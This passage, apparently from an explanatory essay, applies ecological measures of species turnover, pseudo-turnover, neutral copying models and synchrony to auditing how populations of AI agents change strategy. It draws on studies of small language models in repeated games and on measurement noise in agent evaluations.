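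Vellend, Dornelas and colleagues replied in 2017 with *Estimates of local biodiversity change over time stand up to scrutiny*, which is convincing on the length of studies. In the 2014 data, the link between longer studies and greater losses depended on one survey from 1911, which recorded 43 species at a site that never had more than 20 in the following 90 years. Without that data point, the link was no longer statistically significant. The reply also identified two errors in the simulations that Gonzalez and colleagues had used to argue that short series give biased estimates. However, Vellend and colleagues called the geographic bias "undebatable" and could say only that nothing in their data suggested it had hidden a general decline.

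The finding that species richness stayed level is well supported for the kinds of places that ecologists monitor, but much less certain for the world as a whole. The dispute does not affect the evidence that species composition changed at the monitored sites. Audits of agents can have the same sampling problem, because the operators who keep detailed records may not be typical.

Later studies using other methods have also found that the mix of species can change without a general decline in their number. *Archived natural DNA samplers reveal four decades of biodiversity change* (2025) used DNA in stored samples to reconstruct communities of animals, fungi and microbes. Species richness had no universal trend, but composition changed more than expected by chance in every community, as arrivals made up for local extinctions. *Half a Century of Temperate Non‐Forest Vegetation Changes* (2025)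 reports no net loss of plant species, although which species were present changed considerably.

### Separating real turnover from missed species

How fast the mix changes is harder to establish. Rishworth, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-continental analysis of coastal biodiversity change*, studied 66 series of plankton, seabed invertebrates, fish and birds from the German North Sea and the coast of South Africa. The effective number of species rose significantly in ten series and fell in five, with no consistent overall trend. Yet Jaccard dissimilarity between consecutive years averaged 0.29, which they describe as an exchange of 29 per cent of the taxa (species or broader groups) each year. A measure that also accounted for abundance averaged 0.52. Among pairs of years with the same richness, Jaccard dissimilarity ranged from 0 to 0.65. At 0.65, nearly half of the species had been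 replaced by an equal number of others.

Some of this turnover may be false, because a survey can miss a species that is present. Suppose 100 species live at a site in both years and each survey has a 90 per cent chance of detecting each one. On average, 81 species will appear in both surveys and 18 in only one. Jaccard dissimilarity will be about 0.18, even though no species has arrived or left. The same happens if an auditor observes each agent only briefly and misses rare strategies.

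Comparing surveys at different intervals helps to separate missed species from lasting replacement. Missed species add about the same dissimilarity whether surveys are one year or five years apart, whereas lasting replacement adds more as the interval grows. In most of the coastal series, dissimilarity grew with the interval and levelled off after 5 to 15 years, so missed species cannot explain all of it. Buckley and colleagues recommend plotting the dissimilarity of every pair of dates against the time between them. They suggest having at least five dates. This is realistic for most projects, since the median was seven in a review they cite of 548 ecological studies.

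In *Widespread slowdown in short-term species turnover despite accelerating climate change*, Nwankwo and Rossberg (2026) based their method on this idea. They used BioTIME, a public database of repeated surveys, and measured similarity with the Ochiai index, a/√((a + b)(a + c)), where a, b and c have the same meanings as in the Jaccard formula. When richness is constant, the Ochiai index is the fraction of species that remain, so 17 replacements among 100 species give 0.83. They chose it because missed species distort it less than they distort other indices. In a typical community, similarity dropped sharply between surveys one year apart and then declined slowly as the interval increased. They attributed the sharp drop mostly to missed species and measured turnover using only the slope of the slow decline, over intervals of one to five years.

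Climate change sped up around 1975, so the researchers expected species turnover to have sped up too if climate was driving it. But in 809 communities with enough data on both sides of that year, the median rate fell by a third, from 0.0081 to 0.0055 a year. They could detect the fall only by pooling the communities, because the uncertainty for a single community is usually larger than the typical change. Their preferred explanation is that damaged habitats and shrinking regional populations supply fewer new species to replace the old ones. They showed in a simulation that this could happen, but they accept that changes in survey methods may have contributed.

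Pinsky, Hillebrand and colleagues, in *Warming and cooling catalyse widespread temporal turnover in biodiversity* (2025), reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In 42,255 series, turnover was faster where the temperature changed faster, in either direction, with up to 48 per cent of species replaced per decade. Both results can be true because Pinsky and colleagues compared places with one another, while Nwankwo and Rossberg compared earlier and later periods at the same places over short intervals and expect climate to matter more over longer ones. An auditor should therefore give the interval along with any rate of turnover. If Nwankwo and Rossberg are right, turnover can be a sign of a healthy community, so a falling rate is not necessarily reassuring, since it can mean that newcomers have stopped arriving.

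Auditors who follow particular strategies can also mistake regression to the mean for real change. A strategy that was the most common on the first date probably owes part of its lead to chance or measurement error, so its measured share will tend to fall by the second date even if its true share has not changed. *Widespread declines of formerly common species reshape local assemblages over time* (2026), which covers 4,748 sites, estimates this effect and subtracts it before assessing whether common species have declined. Widespread declines remained after the correction.

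### Groups that grow alike

The comparisons so far follow one population through time. If the agents belong to several groups, the groups can also become more or less like one another. Suppose one company's agents use strategies A, B, C and D, and another company's use E, F, G and H. Later, both companies' agents use A, B, C and D. Richness is 4 in each company throughout, but the number of strategies across the two companies has fallen from 8 to 4. An auditor working only for the first company would find no change in which strategies its agents use.

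*Rapid biotic homogenization of marine fish assemblages* (Magurran, Dornelas and colleagues, 2015) describes a gradual version of this in the sea west of Scotland. The study used 29 years of trawl surveys and divided the area into nine bands from south to north. On average, a band had 21.5 species in a year, and the number of species did not change systematically across the area. But the mix of species within the bands moved steadily away from its starting point. The bands also became more similar to one another, as the fish in the colder north came to resemble those further south. The sea had warmed by about 1°C, and faster in the north, so climate is a likely cause, but the evidence is a correlation from one region.

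Local richness can rise while groups become more alike. In *Local-scale increase masks landscape-scale loss*, a 2025 study of grasslands in central Europe, the average number of plant species per plot rose from 18.3 in 2013 to 21 in 2024. The average overlap between plots also rose, from 20.9 to 29 per cent, while the total number of species across all plots had no significant trend. Auditors can check for this convergence by calculating Jaccard or Bray–Curtis dissimilarity between groups on each date, as well as comparing each group with its own past.

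## Telling a change of strategy from random variation

A switching table counts every agent whose label differs between two dates, but some of those agents may have kept the same strategy. The auditor may have mislabelled them on one of the dates, or their strategy may involve chance. Raw turnover therefore overstates change, so auditors need a baseline, which is the turnover they would expect if no agent had changed strategy.

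### Errors in labelling

Suppose a classifier gives each agent one of two strategy labels on each of two dates, and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently on each date. Even if no agent switches, an agent's two labels will differ when the classifier is wrong on exactly one date, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 per cent. Among 100 agents, the auditor will report nine or ten false switches on average.

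The same errors hardly affect the measured mix of strategies. If 60 agents hold strategy A and 40 hold B, the classifier will on average label 59 as A and 41 as B. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in the totals, but each one can add to the count of switches, so a classifier that measures shares well may still be too inaccurate to measure switching.

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rate can correct for it. If a fraction s of agents really switch, the classifier in this example will report a switching rate of 0.095 + 0.81s on average, so a reported rate of 12 per cent implies a true rate of about 3 per cent. This estimate is sensitive to the error rate. The true rate would be about 5 per cent if the classifier's error rate were 4 per cent, and about 1 per cent if it were 6 per cent. The correction also assumes that errors are independent. A classifier that misclassifies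 the same agent in the same way every time creates no false switches.

Economists faced this problem in the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure employment. One wrong answer can make a person appear to change employment status twice, first when it is recorded and again when the next interview corrects it. Poterba and Summers (1984), in *Adjusting the Gross Changes Data*, estimated that conventional figures overstated movement into and out of the labour force by several hundred per cent.

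Ecologists call the equivalent error pseudo-turnover. To measure it, they have two teams survey the same place independently, then divide the number of species that only one team found by the sum of the two teams' species counts. *Analysing the quality of Swiss National Forest Inventory measurements* reports that the result is typically 10 to 30 per cent in vegetation surveys.

*Species turnover reveals hidden effects of decreasing nitrogen deposition* (Roth, Kohli and colleagues, 2019) compared pseudo-turnover with change over time in 129 Swiss mountain meadows. Botanists surveyed each site three times between 2003 and 2017, and the average number of species stayed close to 46. Between the first and second surveys, 37.7 per cent of the species differed, and between the second and third, 35.7 per cent did. But when two botanists surveyed the same site in the same year, their species lists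 differed by 28.8 per cent. At least three-quarters of the apparent turnover could therefore have arisen without any change in the plants. The remainder is probably real, since the gap between the turnover over time and the same-year difference is roughly three times its standard error, although there were only 14 same-year repeat surveys.

An auditor of agents can run the same check by having two people or classifiers label the same week's records independently.

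### The switch rate of a fixed random rule

Perfect records don't solve the problem if strategies involve chance. An agent that each time chooses action A with a probability of 70 per cent, and B otherwise, will switch actions 42 per cent of the time on average, even though its strategy never changes.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, give a formula for the switch rate S when an agent has two possible actions:

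S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Here p is the share of the time the agent chooses A, and ρ is the correlation between consecutive actions. A positive ρ means the agent tends to repeat its last action, and a negative ρ means it tends to alternate. Both p and ρ must stay constant over the period. If the choices are independent, ρ is 0. A followed by B and B followed by A then each have probability p(1 − p), so the chance that two consecutive actions differ is 2p(1 − p).

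That product reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. An agent that chooses independently with a fixed probability therefore cannot have an expected switch rate above 50 per cent. A higher rate requires a negative ρ, whatever p is. Below 50 per cent, the auditor also needs to know p to determine the sign of ρ. At a switch rate of 40 per cent, for example, an agent that splits its actions evenly tends to repeat itself (ρ = 0.2), while an agent that chooses A 80 per cent of the time tends to alternate (ρ = −0.25).

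The limit applies to long-run rates, so a short record can exceed it by luck. Ten rounds give nine chances to switch. A fair coin will switch on five or more of them half the time, and on all nine once in 512 attempts on average.

A switch rate above one half rules out an agent that chooses by coin flip, but not one that follows a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat or "do the opposite of last time".

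### Separating drift from randomness

If the auditor knows the agent's probability of choosing A on each occasion, they can split expected switching into two parts. Let p be the probability on one occasion and q the probability on the next. If the agent draws its two actions independently from these probabilities, the chance that they differ is:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]

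The squared term measures drift, the change in the probability itself. The terms in square brackets measure the randomness of the two choices. Multiplying out both sides confirms that the split is exact.

| Agent | Probability of A, then next time | Drift | Randomness | Expected switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coin-flipper | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strict alternator | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
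| Large move in probability | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

An agent can drift without changing its strategy. The alternator has the maximum drift because its situation includes its own last action and so changes every time. To test for a new strategy, the auditor should compare the agent's action probabilities in the same situation on different dates.

Slow change has almost no effect on this measure. If an agent's probability of choosing A falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in 80 equal steps, each step adds only 0.0001 to expected switching, and these contributions total 0.008 of a switch over the whole period. This is another reason to compare each agent with its record from a fixed starting date.

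Auditors can read these probabilities directly from some language models. For other agents, they can restore the same history many times and count how often the agent chooses each action.

### Four small language models in repeated games

Lorè and colleagues applied these measures to Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds, choosing A or B each round without knowing when the game would end. The four games assigned payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders. In the prisoner's dilemma, B means defecting. In Harmony, A always gives a higher payoff, so the players' interests don't conflict.

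The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business rivalry or a friendship. In half the games, the players exchanged one short, non-binding message before each round. The researchers tested 100 pairs for every combination, 19,200 in total, and excluded 39 because of errors.

Without messages, agents switched actions on 63.8 per cent of occasions, compared with 18.9 per cent with messages. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five. The overall averages hide large differences between the models:

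| Model | Switch rate without messages | Switch rate with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

Without messages, two models switched almost every time and the other two switched about a third of the time, so none had a switch rate near 63.8 per cent.

Chance cannot explain the alternation. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents and 83.2 per cent of Granite agents switched actions at all nine opportunities. An agent choosing between the two actions at random, with equal probability, would do so 0.2 per cent of the time. Tit-for-tat cannot explain most of the alternation either. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same action never switch, and two who open with different actions alternate out of step. But among Qwen pairs in Harmony in which both players alternated perfectly,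 73 per cent were in step, both choosing A in one round and B in the next.

Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat the last letter they produced. They did not test this by changing how they presented the earlier rounds. If they are right, the agents followed one crude rule throughout and never changed strategy, despite a switch rate of over 90 per cent.

Gemma's switching in a third game, Stag Hunt, looks different. Without messages it chose A 90.9 per cent of the time. An agent choosing independently at that rate would switch on 16.6 per cent of occasions, and Gemma switched on 16.7 per cent. A fixed random rule could therefore explain this rate, but so could a mixture of agents that never switched and agents that switched often.

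### How messages affected drift and randomness

To find out how messages reduced switching, the researchers replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message, and measured the model's probability of choosing A. The partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Of this, 8.7 points came from choices becoming less random and 4.2 from less drift. Irrelevant text, including "The sky is blue", reduced switching by 7.4 points, but less than 1 point of that came from less drift.

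In Gemma and Granite, the partner's message made choices less random but increased drift by at least as much, so expected switching hardly changed. An auditor looking only at the switch rate would have missed both effects. These replays used histories from games with messages, so this split between randomness and drift does not describe the near-constant alternation in games without messages.

Another test showed that a model can switch often with little randomness in its choices. When the researchers removed one component of Qwen's internal activity during prisoner's dilemma games with messages, its switch rate rose from 6 to 70 per cent, yet each choice remained nearly certain. They didn't repeat the test with a randomly chosen component, so removing other components might also have increased switching.

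### Whether the group average was level

Lorè and colleagues point out that the share of each action can stay constant while every agent alternates between actions. That requires half the agents to be out of step with the other half. If they all alternate in step, the share choosing A jumps between 0 and 100 per cent.

Their paper doesn't show which of these happened, because it reports the share of A over all ten rounds combined. For Qwen in Harmony, that share was 50.1 per cent. An agent that alternates for ten rounds chooses A exactly five times whichever action it starts with, so the share would be about 50 per cent in either case.

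An earlier paper on the same four models, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), gives a partial answer. Lore and Heydari calculated average cooperation in each round of the prisoner's dilemma across 100 games, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages, and measured the typical distance between the averages and the curve. This distance would be about 0.52 if every agent alternated in unison between cooperating and defecting.

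Without messages, Qwen's distance was between 0.31 and 0.41 under four of the six descriptions of the game, and Granite's was between 0.19 and 0.37 under all six. A distance of 0.37 corresponds to average cooperation moving up or down by about 70 percentage points every round. At temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable answer instead of sampling, the distance was 0.52 for Qwen under five descriptions and for Granite under all six.

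In this game, the group averages for Qwen and Granite were usually far from level. A round-by-round chart would have shown the alternation, which an average over the whole game would have hidden. Falcon and Gemma are better examples of hidden switching. Their averages stayed within 0.1 of a smooth curve, though the curve could rise or fall. In the later study's prisoner's dilemma games, Falcon switched on 52 per cent of occasions and Gemma on 44 per cent. Neither paper gives round-by-round averages for the other three games.

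All four models are small, and they answered with a single letter. The researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. The results show what can happen in a group of agents, but they don't estimate how often the most capable current models switch strategies.

### Shuffled records

One can build a simple baseline by shuffling an agent's own actions many times and counting the switches in each shuffled version. Shuffling preserves how often the agent chose each action but removes any pattern in time. It also handles short records correctly. With five As and five Bs, a random order has an average of five switches out of nine opportunities, or 56 per cent, slightly more than the 50 per cent it would approach in a long record with equal numbers of each.

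An alternator's nine switches are well above that baseline. An agent that plays A five times and then B five times switches only once, which is well below it. The second agent is more likely to have changed strategy, so a real change can lower the switch rate. To look for such a change, the auditor should compare the share of A in the first and second halves of the record. Only 2 of the 252 possible orders of five As and five Bs put all the As in the same half.

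This test can wrongly indicate a change of strategy when an agent follows a fixed rule of repeating its last action most of the time, because that rule also produces long runs of As and Bs. Shuffling whole blocks of consecutive actions preserves most of these runs and gives a fairer baseline, as long as the record is long enough to contain many blocks.

An auditor could also compare newly adopted strategies with random selections of those already in use, to check whether the new ones are riskier. Roth and colleagues used this method to study meadow plants. They compared the species that colonised each meadow with 1,000 random selections of the same number of species from that meadow's own list. The colonising species tended to prefer poorer soils, even though the average nutrient preference of the plants was 3.20 on a five-point scale in all three survey periods.

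### Repeated runs of an unchanged agent

If the auditor can run the agent, the most direct baseline is to run it twice without changing anything. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI models that build web applications, did this by accident. It compared a coding model working alone with the same model receiving feedback from a simulated user. The feedback came only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts had the same setup in both conditions, including a temperature of 0. Even so, the result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent) for one model and on 12.7 per cent for another.

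An auditor who found the same number of changed results after a software update would have no evidence that the update had any effect. The total number of passes would show little sign of these changes. If 113 results flip independently and are equally likely to go either way, the total will typically change by about 11, or 1 percentage point.

Part of this variation can come from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools and images, uses a language model as the judge. Its developers ran the whole test three times, then had the judge grade the same records three times. Across complete runs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Regrading alone gave 1.0 and 0.8 points. Three runs are too few for a precise comparison, but the judge's inconsistency was not negligible. Auditors who use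 a model to label strategies should run the same check.

A baseline must also match the conditions in which the agent works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a stated margin of error. Its developers checked that two samples of an unchanged model gave the same reading within that margin, then trained models to change by known amounts. Letting the models reason for a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) before answering hid most of the change. An auditor who tests an agent with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that appears when the operator turns reasoning off to save money. The study covered only two small open models.

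Keeping the reference agent unchanged can be difficult because providers can alter a model without renaming it, a problem that *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses. Auditors can avoid this problem by using a stored copy of the model. If they can only reach the model through the provider, they should do the repeat runs close together to leave less time for an unannounced change.

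### Strategies copied at random

Repeated runs show how much one agent varies, but a population can also change because agents copy one another. The baseline for this kind of change is a neutral model, in which no strategy is better than any other. At each step, every agent either copies the strategy of a randomly chosen agent or, with a small probability μ, invents a new one. Some strategies become common and others die out purely by chance.

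*Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (Evans and Giometto, 2011) uses simulations of this process to find how quickly a list of the y most popular items changes. It tests an earlier formula, 2y√μ, for the number of items entering the list plus the number leaving it at each step. In a population of 1,000 agents with μ at 1 per cent, the formula gives 2 for the top ten, so at every step about one of the ten most common strategies would be replaced by one that was no better.

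Evans and Giometto found that the formula is only approximate. Turnover also depends somewhat on the size of the population, and when new items are rare, it is twice the number of new items per step. The formula fails if agents update one at a time rather than all together. Auditors should therefore simulate the copying process they think agents use rather than rely on the formula. They should also estimate μ from records of new strategies, because choosing the value that best fits the observed turnover would make the test circular.

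A good match with the neutral model wouldn't prove that agents copy at random. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) warns that other kinds of copying may produce very similar predictions, which also makes a mismatch hard to interpret. The model is most useful as a caution against assuming that a strategy spread because it worked.

### Turnover without an outside cause

Turnover can exceed every chance-based baseline and still have no outside cause. *Intrinsic ecological dynamics drive biodiversity turnover in model metacommunities* (O’Sullivan, Terry and Rossberg, 2021) describes a simulation of competing species in a landscape of connected patches. The researchers added species until the landscape was full, then ran the simulation with a fixed environment and no further arrivals from outside.

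In landscapes of up to eight patches, the populations eventually stopped changing. With 16 to 32 patches, local communities often cycled between a few combinations of species. With 128 or more, the mix of species in each patch changed continuously and rarely, if ever, returned to an earlier state. The number of species in a patch fluctuated only slightly.

The mechanism resembles rock-paper-scissors. Suppose species B can displace A, C can displace B, and A can displace C. If a few individuals of each species keep arriving from neighbouring patches, another species can always displace the dominant one. With many species, so many sequences of displacement are possible that the community need not repeat itself, even though the rules of competition stay the same.

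It is less certain that this explains much of the turnover in nature. Nwankwo and Rossberg argue that it dominates over intervals of one to five years, but they infer this indirectly from the slowdown in turnover.

An auditor can get a baseline for the whole population by running all the agents together with every outside input held fixed, as in the simulations. Turnover that continues in such a run can happen without a new model, a market shock or an attacker. The run should match the real population's size and variety as closely as possible, because a test with a handful of agents might settle down, as the eight-patch landscapes did, and lead the auditor to blame an outside cause for turnover that the full population generates by itself.

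## Finding out what keeps the total steady

An auditor who has shown that turnover exceeds the baseline still has to explain why the group metric stayed level. The agents' separate variations may average out, some agents may compensate for others, or all of them may adjust to a shared capacity. Their different strategies may also have the same effect on the metric, or something outside the population may hold it steady. Several of these causes can operate together, and each fails under different conditions. For example, an average over independent agents stops being steady when they all start reacting to the same news, and a cap on the total stops working when someone lifts it.

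### Averaging over independent agents

Suppose 10,000 agents each choose A or B every day by flipping a fair coin. About half of them will choose differently from the day before, but the share choosing A will barely move. Its standard deviation is √(0.25/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points, so on about 95 per cent of days it will be between 49 and 51 per cent.

This depends on the agents being independent. If *n* agents flip fair coins and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the share is:

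(0.25/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises tenfold, to about 5 percentage points. A weak shared influence is enough to cause this. For example, all the agents might read the same news, which raises everyone's probability of choosing A to 55 per cent on a random half of the days and lowers it to 45 per cent on the rest. Each agent still makes its own random choice, but the correlation between any two agents' choices is now exactly 0.01.

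Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. The standard deviation for a million independent agents would be 0.05 points, but with a correlation of 0.01 it would still be 5 points. That correlation is very hard to find by comparing agents in pairs, since an auditor would need about 40,000 days of records for it to be twice its standard error. The auditor can detect it much sooner from the total, because swings of 5 points are obvious within a few weeks to someone who knows that independent agents would produce swings of half a point.

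### The variance of a sum

The same reasoning applies to parts of any size, whether they are single agents or groups of agents with the same strategy. If a total T is the sum of parts X₁, X₂ and so on, its variance is:

var(T) = (sum of the variances of the parts) + 2 × (sum of the covariances of all pairs)

A covariance is positive if two parts tend to be above their averages at the same time, and negative if one tends to be above when the other is below. Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, compare the variance of the total with the largest value it could have, which it reaches when all the parts move in perfect unison. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the standard deviations of the parts, their synchrony index is:

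φ = var(T)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²

The index is 0 if the total never changes and 1 if the parts move as one. Taking the square root of both sides and rearranging gives the standard deviation of the total, √φ × (σ₁ + σ₂ + …). Dividing this by the total's mean, M, gives its relative variability, or coefficient of variation. If part *i* has mean mᵢ, then σᵢ/M is the same as (mᵢ/M) × (σᵢ/mᵢ), which is the part's share of the total multiplied by its own relative variability. Therefore:

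relative variability of the total = √φ × average relative variability of the parts

The average weights each part by its share of the total. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut, Connolly and He, 2012) derives this result and shows that it holds for any part sizes and any correlations between the parts, assuming each part fluctuates around a fixed mean.

For example, suppose agents with strategy A together place 300 orders a day on average, agents with strategy B together place 100, and each group's daily total has a standard deviation of 30. The relative variability is 10 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, and the average weighted by order volume is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30, or 15 per cent. If the correlation between the groups is −0.5, the variance of the total is 900 + 900 − 900, or 900. The synchrony index is 900/60², or 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. The relative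 variability of the total is half of 15 per cent, or 7.5 per cent, which is the same as dividing the total's standard deviation of 30 by its mean of 400.

The weights matter when one part is much larger than the rest. If one steady agent places 95 per cent of all orders, the total will be steady even if the other agents are erratic and nothing offsets their swings.

The synchrony index can mislead when there are many parts, because it is close to 0 for any large population of independent agents. The variance ratio avoids this problem by dividing the variance of the total by the sum of the parts' variances. Gonzalez and Loreau (2009), in *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities*, explain that it equals 1 when the covariances add up to zero, exceeds 1 when the parts tend to move together, and falls below 1 when they tend to offset one another. Here are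 both measures for 10,000 agents who each choose A half the time:

| How the agents choose | Average correlation | Standard deviation of the share | Synchrony index | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly half choose A every day | −0.0001 | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Independent coin flips | 0 | 0.5 points | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Coin flips influenced by shared news | 0.01 | 5 points | 0.0101 | 101 |

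The synchrony index is about 0.01 or less in all three cases, but the variance ratio clearly distinguishes them. The first row also shows that perfect coordination can be almost undetectable in pairs of agents, because the average correlation among *n* agents cannot be lower than −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.0001 here.

### Compensation

Compensation means that a decline in one part of the population causes another part to rise. If a company's main purchasing program goes offline and a backup program places the orders instead, total orders stay the same.

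A negative covariance is not enough to show that agents are reacting to each other. Suppose some trading programs buy after the price falls and others buy after it rises. Their purchases will tend to offset each other even if neither group reacts to the other. If the exchange suspended the first group, the second would carry on as before and total purchases would drop.

Compensation can also be partial and slow. Gonzalez and Loreau describe a 30-year study in which ecologists removed three dominant species of kangaroo rat from experimental plots. None of the other resident rodents made up for the loss, and if the ecologists had stopped after ten years, they would have found no compensation. In the mid-1990s a species of pocket mouse colonised the plots, and about 20 years after the removal it had replaced 66 per cent of the energy the kangaroo rats used to consume.

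### How common compensation is in nature

Many ecologists used to assume that competition steadies the total number or mass of organisms in a community. When one species does badly, its competitors should have more food and increase. Loreau and de Mazancourt argue that this is usually wrong, because competition makes the species' swings larger as well as more opposed. In their model, if all species have the same growth rate and compete equally, the square of the total's relative variability is:

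(φₑσₑ² + σ_d²/N)/(r(2 − r))

Here σₑ² is the strength of environmental fluctuations, φₑ is the synchrony of the species' immediate responses to them, σ_d² measures chance variation in births and deaths, N is the average total biomass and r is the growth rate. Stronger competition affects the result only by lowering N, which makes the total slightly more variable.

They illustrate this with two simulated species whose growth rates differ somewhat. Without competition, the correlation between the species was 0.02 and the total's relative variability was 2.8 per cent. With strong competition, the correlation fell to −0.74, but the total's variability rose to 4.3 per cent. A strongly negative correlation is therefore not evidence that the total is steadier than it would otherwise be. In the model, differences in how species respond to the same weather steady the total most dependably. Competition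 can also help, particularly when one species recovers from disturbances much faster than another.

The field evidence has been controversial since 2007, when Houlahan and colleagues examined 41 communities of plants and animals in *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities*. They reasoned that if competition drove yearly changes, species would covary negatively on average. They found that species tended to covary positively, and concluded that physical conditions such as temperature and rainfall mattered more than competition.

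Gonzalez and Loreau called this premature because the study had not tested whether its results differed from chance and had left out the rodents from the kangaroo rat site. They also pointed out that positive covariances can coexist with compensation when the size of the whole community varies. The same is true of trading programs, since every strategy may place more orders on a busy day, making their order counts rise together even if one strategy is taking business from another.

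Ranta and colleagues used simulations to challenge the method itself. They found that negative covariance "can be absent even in strongly competitive communities" and can appear where there is no competition (quoted in Houlahan, Cottenie and colleagues, 2008, *The utility of covariances*). In their reply, Houlahan and colleagues considered what each kind of example shows and how useful the method is in general, given these results.

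Later work supports the original finding about how species fluctuate. Tredennick and colleagues, including de Mazancourt and Loreau, who had developed much of the theory, reached the conclusion stated in the title of their 2016 paper, *Environmental responses, not species interactions, determine species synchrony in natural plant communities*. Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026), in *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities*, studied 124 communities of mammals, birds and reptiles over an average of 22 years. The average correlation between species was positive in about 84 per cent of them. In 46 per cent of all the communities, the correlation was positive but the total was still much steadier than its parts, because the species' ups and downs did not coincide exactly. The classic pattern of compensation, in which correlations are negative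 and the total is much steadier than its parts, was rare.

Houlahan and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that species mostly rise and fall together from year to year. But as their critics pointed out, we can learn little from this about whether species compete, or about what happens over shorter or longer periods. In one pond experiment that Gonzalez and Loreau describe, researchers added nutrients in pulses. The variance ratio for the animal plankton was above 1 over periods of 10 to 20 days, in time with the pulses, but below 1 over 60 days.

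Ecologists still disagree about where to look for compensation. Gonzalez and Loreau point to plankton studies that found it within a single year. *Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community* instead recommends looking between groups of species with different ecological roles, and over more than five years if the seasons are the main influence. An auditor who doesn't know which period or grouping matters should calculate the variance ratio for several of each. A ratio of 1 for the whole population can also result from positive covariances in one group cancelling negative ones in another.

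Long-term trends are another source of error. If strategy A falls steadily from 1,000 orders a day to none over a year while strategy B rises from none to 1,000, their covariance will be strongly negative, even if they move up and down together from one day to the next. To remove most of this effect, Picó and colleagues replaced the ordinary variance with one based on three consecutive observations, x₁, x₂ and x₃:

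average of (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)²/6

This measure is zero for any straight-line trend and, on average, equals the ordinary variance for independent random values. The correction weakened the link between synchrony and the steadiness of the total, so some of what had looked like species offsetting each other from year to year was slow replacement.

### Feedback towards a capacity

In Arthur's bar problem, agents respond to the total rather than to particular rivals. The same can happen when many programs share a server and each sends fewer requests when replies are slow. Their response doesn't depend on which agents caused the overload, so the total can recover even if every agent is replaced.

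How steady feedback keeps the total depends on how strongly the agents react. Suppose any gap between the total and the capacity carries over to the next day, except that the agents together correct a fraction *k* of it, and that new random variation with standard deviation *s* arrives every day. The standard deviation of the gap is then:

*s*/√(*k*(2 − *k*))

The standard deviation is smallest when *k* is 1 and the agents correct exactly the whole gap. It rises to about 2.3*s* both when *k* is 0.1, because they correct too little, and when *k* is 1.9, because they overshoot by nearly the whole gap. At 2 or above, the swings never settle. The growth rate *r* has the same role in Loreau and de Mazancourt's formula, where variability is also lowest at 1 and rises sharply towards 0 and 2.

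A population that relies on feedback can therefore become unstable even if no agent malfunctions. An update that makes every agent react twice as strongly could move *k* from 0.95 to 1.9. Delays are similarly dangerous because agents that see an old total keep correcting a gap that has already closed.

### Strategies with the same effect

Sometimes the old and new strategies contribute equally to the metric, so nothing needs to offset the change. The best-studied example in ecology is reactors that turn organic waste into methane. Fernández and colleagues reported in 1999 that the bacteria in one such reactor kept changing under constant conditions, while the reactor's performance held steady. *Correlations between molecular and operational parameters in continuous lab-scale anaerobic reactors* reports that the microbial communities in other reactors of this kind changed by 30 to 75 per cent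 every 18 days, including during periods of stable performance.

Part of the explanation is that different microbes can carry out the same reaction. Both *Methanosaeta* and *Methanosarcina* can make methane from acetate. *Functionally redundant but dissimilar microbial communities within biogas reactors treating maize silage* describes replacing some of the maize in the reactors' feed with sugar beet. *Methanosarcina*, which tolerates more acetate, became dominant as the share of sugar beet rose from 14 to 25 per cent, but these community shifts did not clearly affect the rate of biogas production.

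*Biodiversity-function relationships in methanogenic communities* concluded instead that such communities have little redundancy and that any loss of diversity is likely to reduce methane production. The results are compatible if a reactor can maintain production when one species replaces another that does the same job, but not when the total number of species falls. Auditors should therefore distinguish agents switching to equivalent strategies from a population losing strategies.

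Turnover may even help keep the output steady. Fernández Scavino, Hashsham and colleagues gave two sets of methane-producing communities a sudden dose of glucose. In one set, the mix of microbes changed considerably and then returned to its earlier state. In the other, the mix changed less, but the communities' function was less stable. An auditor who treated every change in the mix as a warning sign would have been more concerned about the set whose function was more stable.

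Strategies that have the same effect in one situation may have different effects in another. For example, two trading programs may have the same effect except in a market crash. The mix could then shift towards the riskier program for months without changing the total, so monitoring the total would not reveal the growing risk.

### Outside limits and controllers

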